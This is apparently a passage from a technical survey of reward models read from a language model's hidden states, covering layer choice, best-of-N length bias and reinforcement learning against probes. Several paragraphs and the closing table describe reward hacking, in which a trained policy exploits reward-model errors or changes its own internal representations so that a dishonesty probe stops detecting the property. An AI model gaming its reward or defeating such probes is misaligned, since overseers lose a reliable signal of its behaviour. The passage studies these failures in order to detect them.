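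The study compared layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 on paraphrased pairs. Sparse features detected the rewrites much better than ordinary hidden states at all four layers, and did slightly better at the earlier ones. The learned correction worked about equally well at every layer. Subtracting an average direction from ordinary hidden states depended much more on depth, and repaired almost none of the flips at the deeper layers. The best layer for correcting a reward model therefore depends on the method, and needn't be the layer the reward head reads.

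### Best-of-N selection

Accuracy on pairs doesn't show how a reward model behaves when choosing among many replies. In best-of-N selection, a language model generates N replies and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This favours good replies, but also replies that the reward model overrates.

Suppose a reward is the sum of a reply's true quality and an independent error, each with a standard deviation of 1. The reward then has a standard deviation of √2. If the rewards are normally distributed, the highest of 64 is on average about 2.34 standard deviations, or 3.3 points, above the mean. Only half of that, about 1.7 points, comes from better quality, and the rest is error. If the errors depend on length, the chosen replies will also become steadily longer or shorter as the number of candidates grows.

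Fein and colleagues ran this test with 64 replies to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Removing the length direction cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. On new mathematics questions, it cut the correlation from 0.076 to 0.007 and raised the accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. They found the length direction for AlpacaEval using other prompts from the same source, so the result doesn't show that a direction found on mathematics questions would work on AlpacaEval.

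A developer comparing two layers should therefore compare the replies that their heads choose.

### Training a model against the reward

Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a reward model than best-of-N because the model being trained, the policy, can learn to write replies unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If the reward comes from a probe on the policy's own hidden states, the policy may also change how it represents a property, which raises the probe's score without changing the behaviour. Using a separate frozen backbone for the reward model avoids this second problem, though the policy can still exploit the reward model's errors.

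*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes an experiment that fits probes for an unwanted property, such as dishonesty, and uses their scores on the model's new replies as the training signal. The experiment varies the number of probes, whether they are linear, and whether they stay fixed or update as the model changes. After training, it measures whether behaviour has improved and whether the property is still detectable. Both measurements are needed because a low probe score could mean that the model has become more honest or that the probe no longer works.

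*SparseRM* provides some evidence that a reward from internal features can help during training. Compared with no filtering, five rounds of filtered training raised accuracy on the safety pairs from 73.4% to 79.5% in Gemma-2-2B and from 78.1% to 79.9% in Gemma-2-9B. But the reward model was used only to discard pairs, which tests it far less severely than maximising its score would. The paper also reports only the best checkpoint, which could hide a decline in later rounds. The results therefore don't show whether the reward would remain useful under prolonged optimisation.

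*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes LaSeR, in which a model's score for its own reply, read at the last token, guides reinforcement learning. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) fits a linear probe to layer 19 of Qwen3-4B, just past the middle, and keeps refitting it during training. The probe estimates expected reward, with a correlation of 0.834, but does not supply the reward itself. This is a safer use of a middle layer, because the policy can't increase its reward simply by raising the probe's estimate.

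During policy training, the developer should regularly compare new replies with those from the starting model, using people or a judge that plays no part in the training. If the reward rises while these comparisons stop improving, the policy is probably exploiting the reward model. The table lists this and other signs of failure:

| Sign | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy on the source data, near chance on a new dataset | The head learned a cue specific to the source, or training damaged general features | Fit a new head to the original frozen backbone and compare both on several new datasets |
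| An earlier layer wins on validation data but not elsewhere | The validation data test a narrow skill | Choose the layer again, leaving out one source dataset at a time |
| Rankings change when the wording changes | The head depends on particular words | Paraphrase pairs with two different models and have people confirm the preferences |
| Much lower accuracy when the worse reply has richer formatting | Formatting bias | Score the same replies with and without Markdown |
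| Best-of-N replies get longer or shorter as N grows | Length bias | Measure the correlation between reward and length within each prompt |
| A correction helps on hard pairs but ruins easy ones | The correction reversed the bias | Repeat with a weaker correction and check pairs with matching formatting |
| Reward rises during training but replies don't improve | The policy exploits the reward model, or a probe on its own hidden states no longer works | Have people compare replies blind, and fit a new probe to freshly labelled replies |
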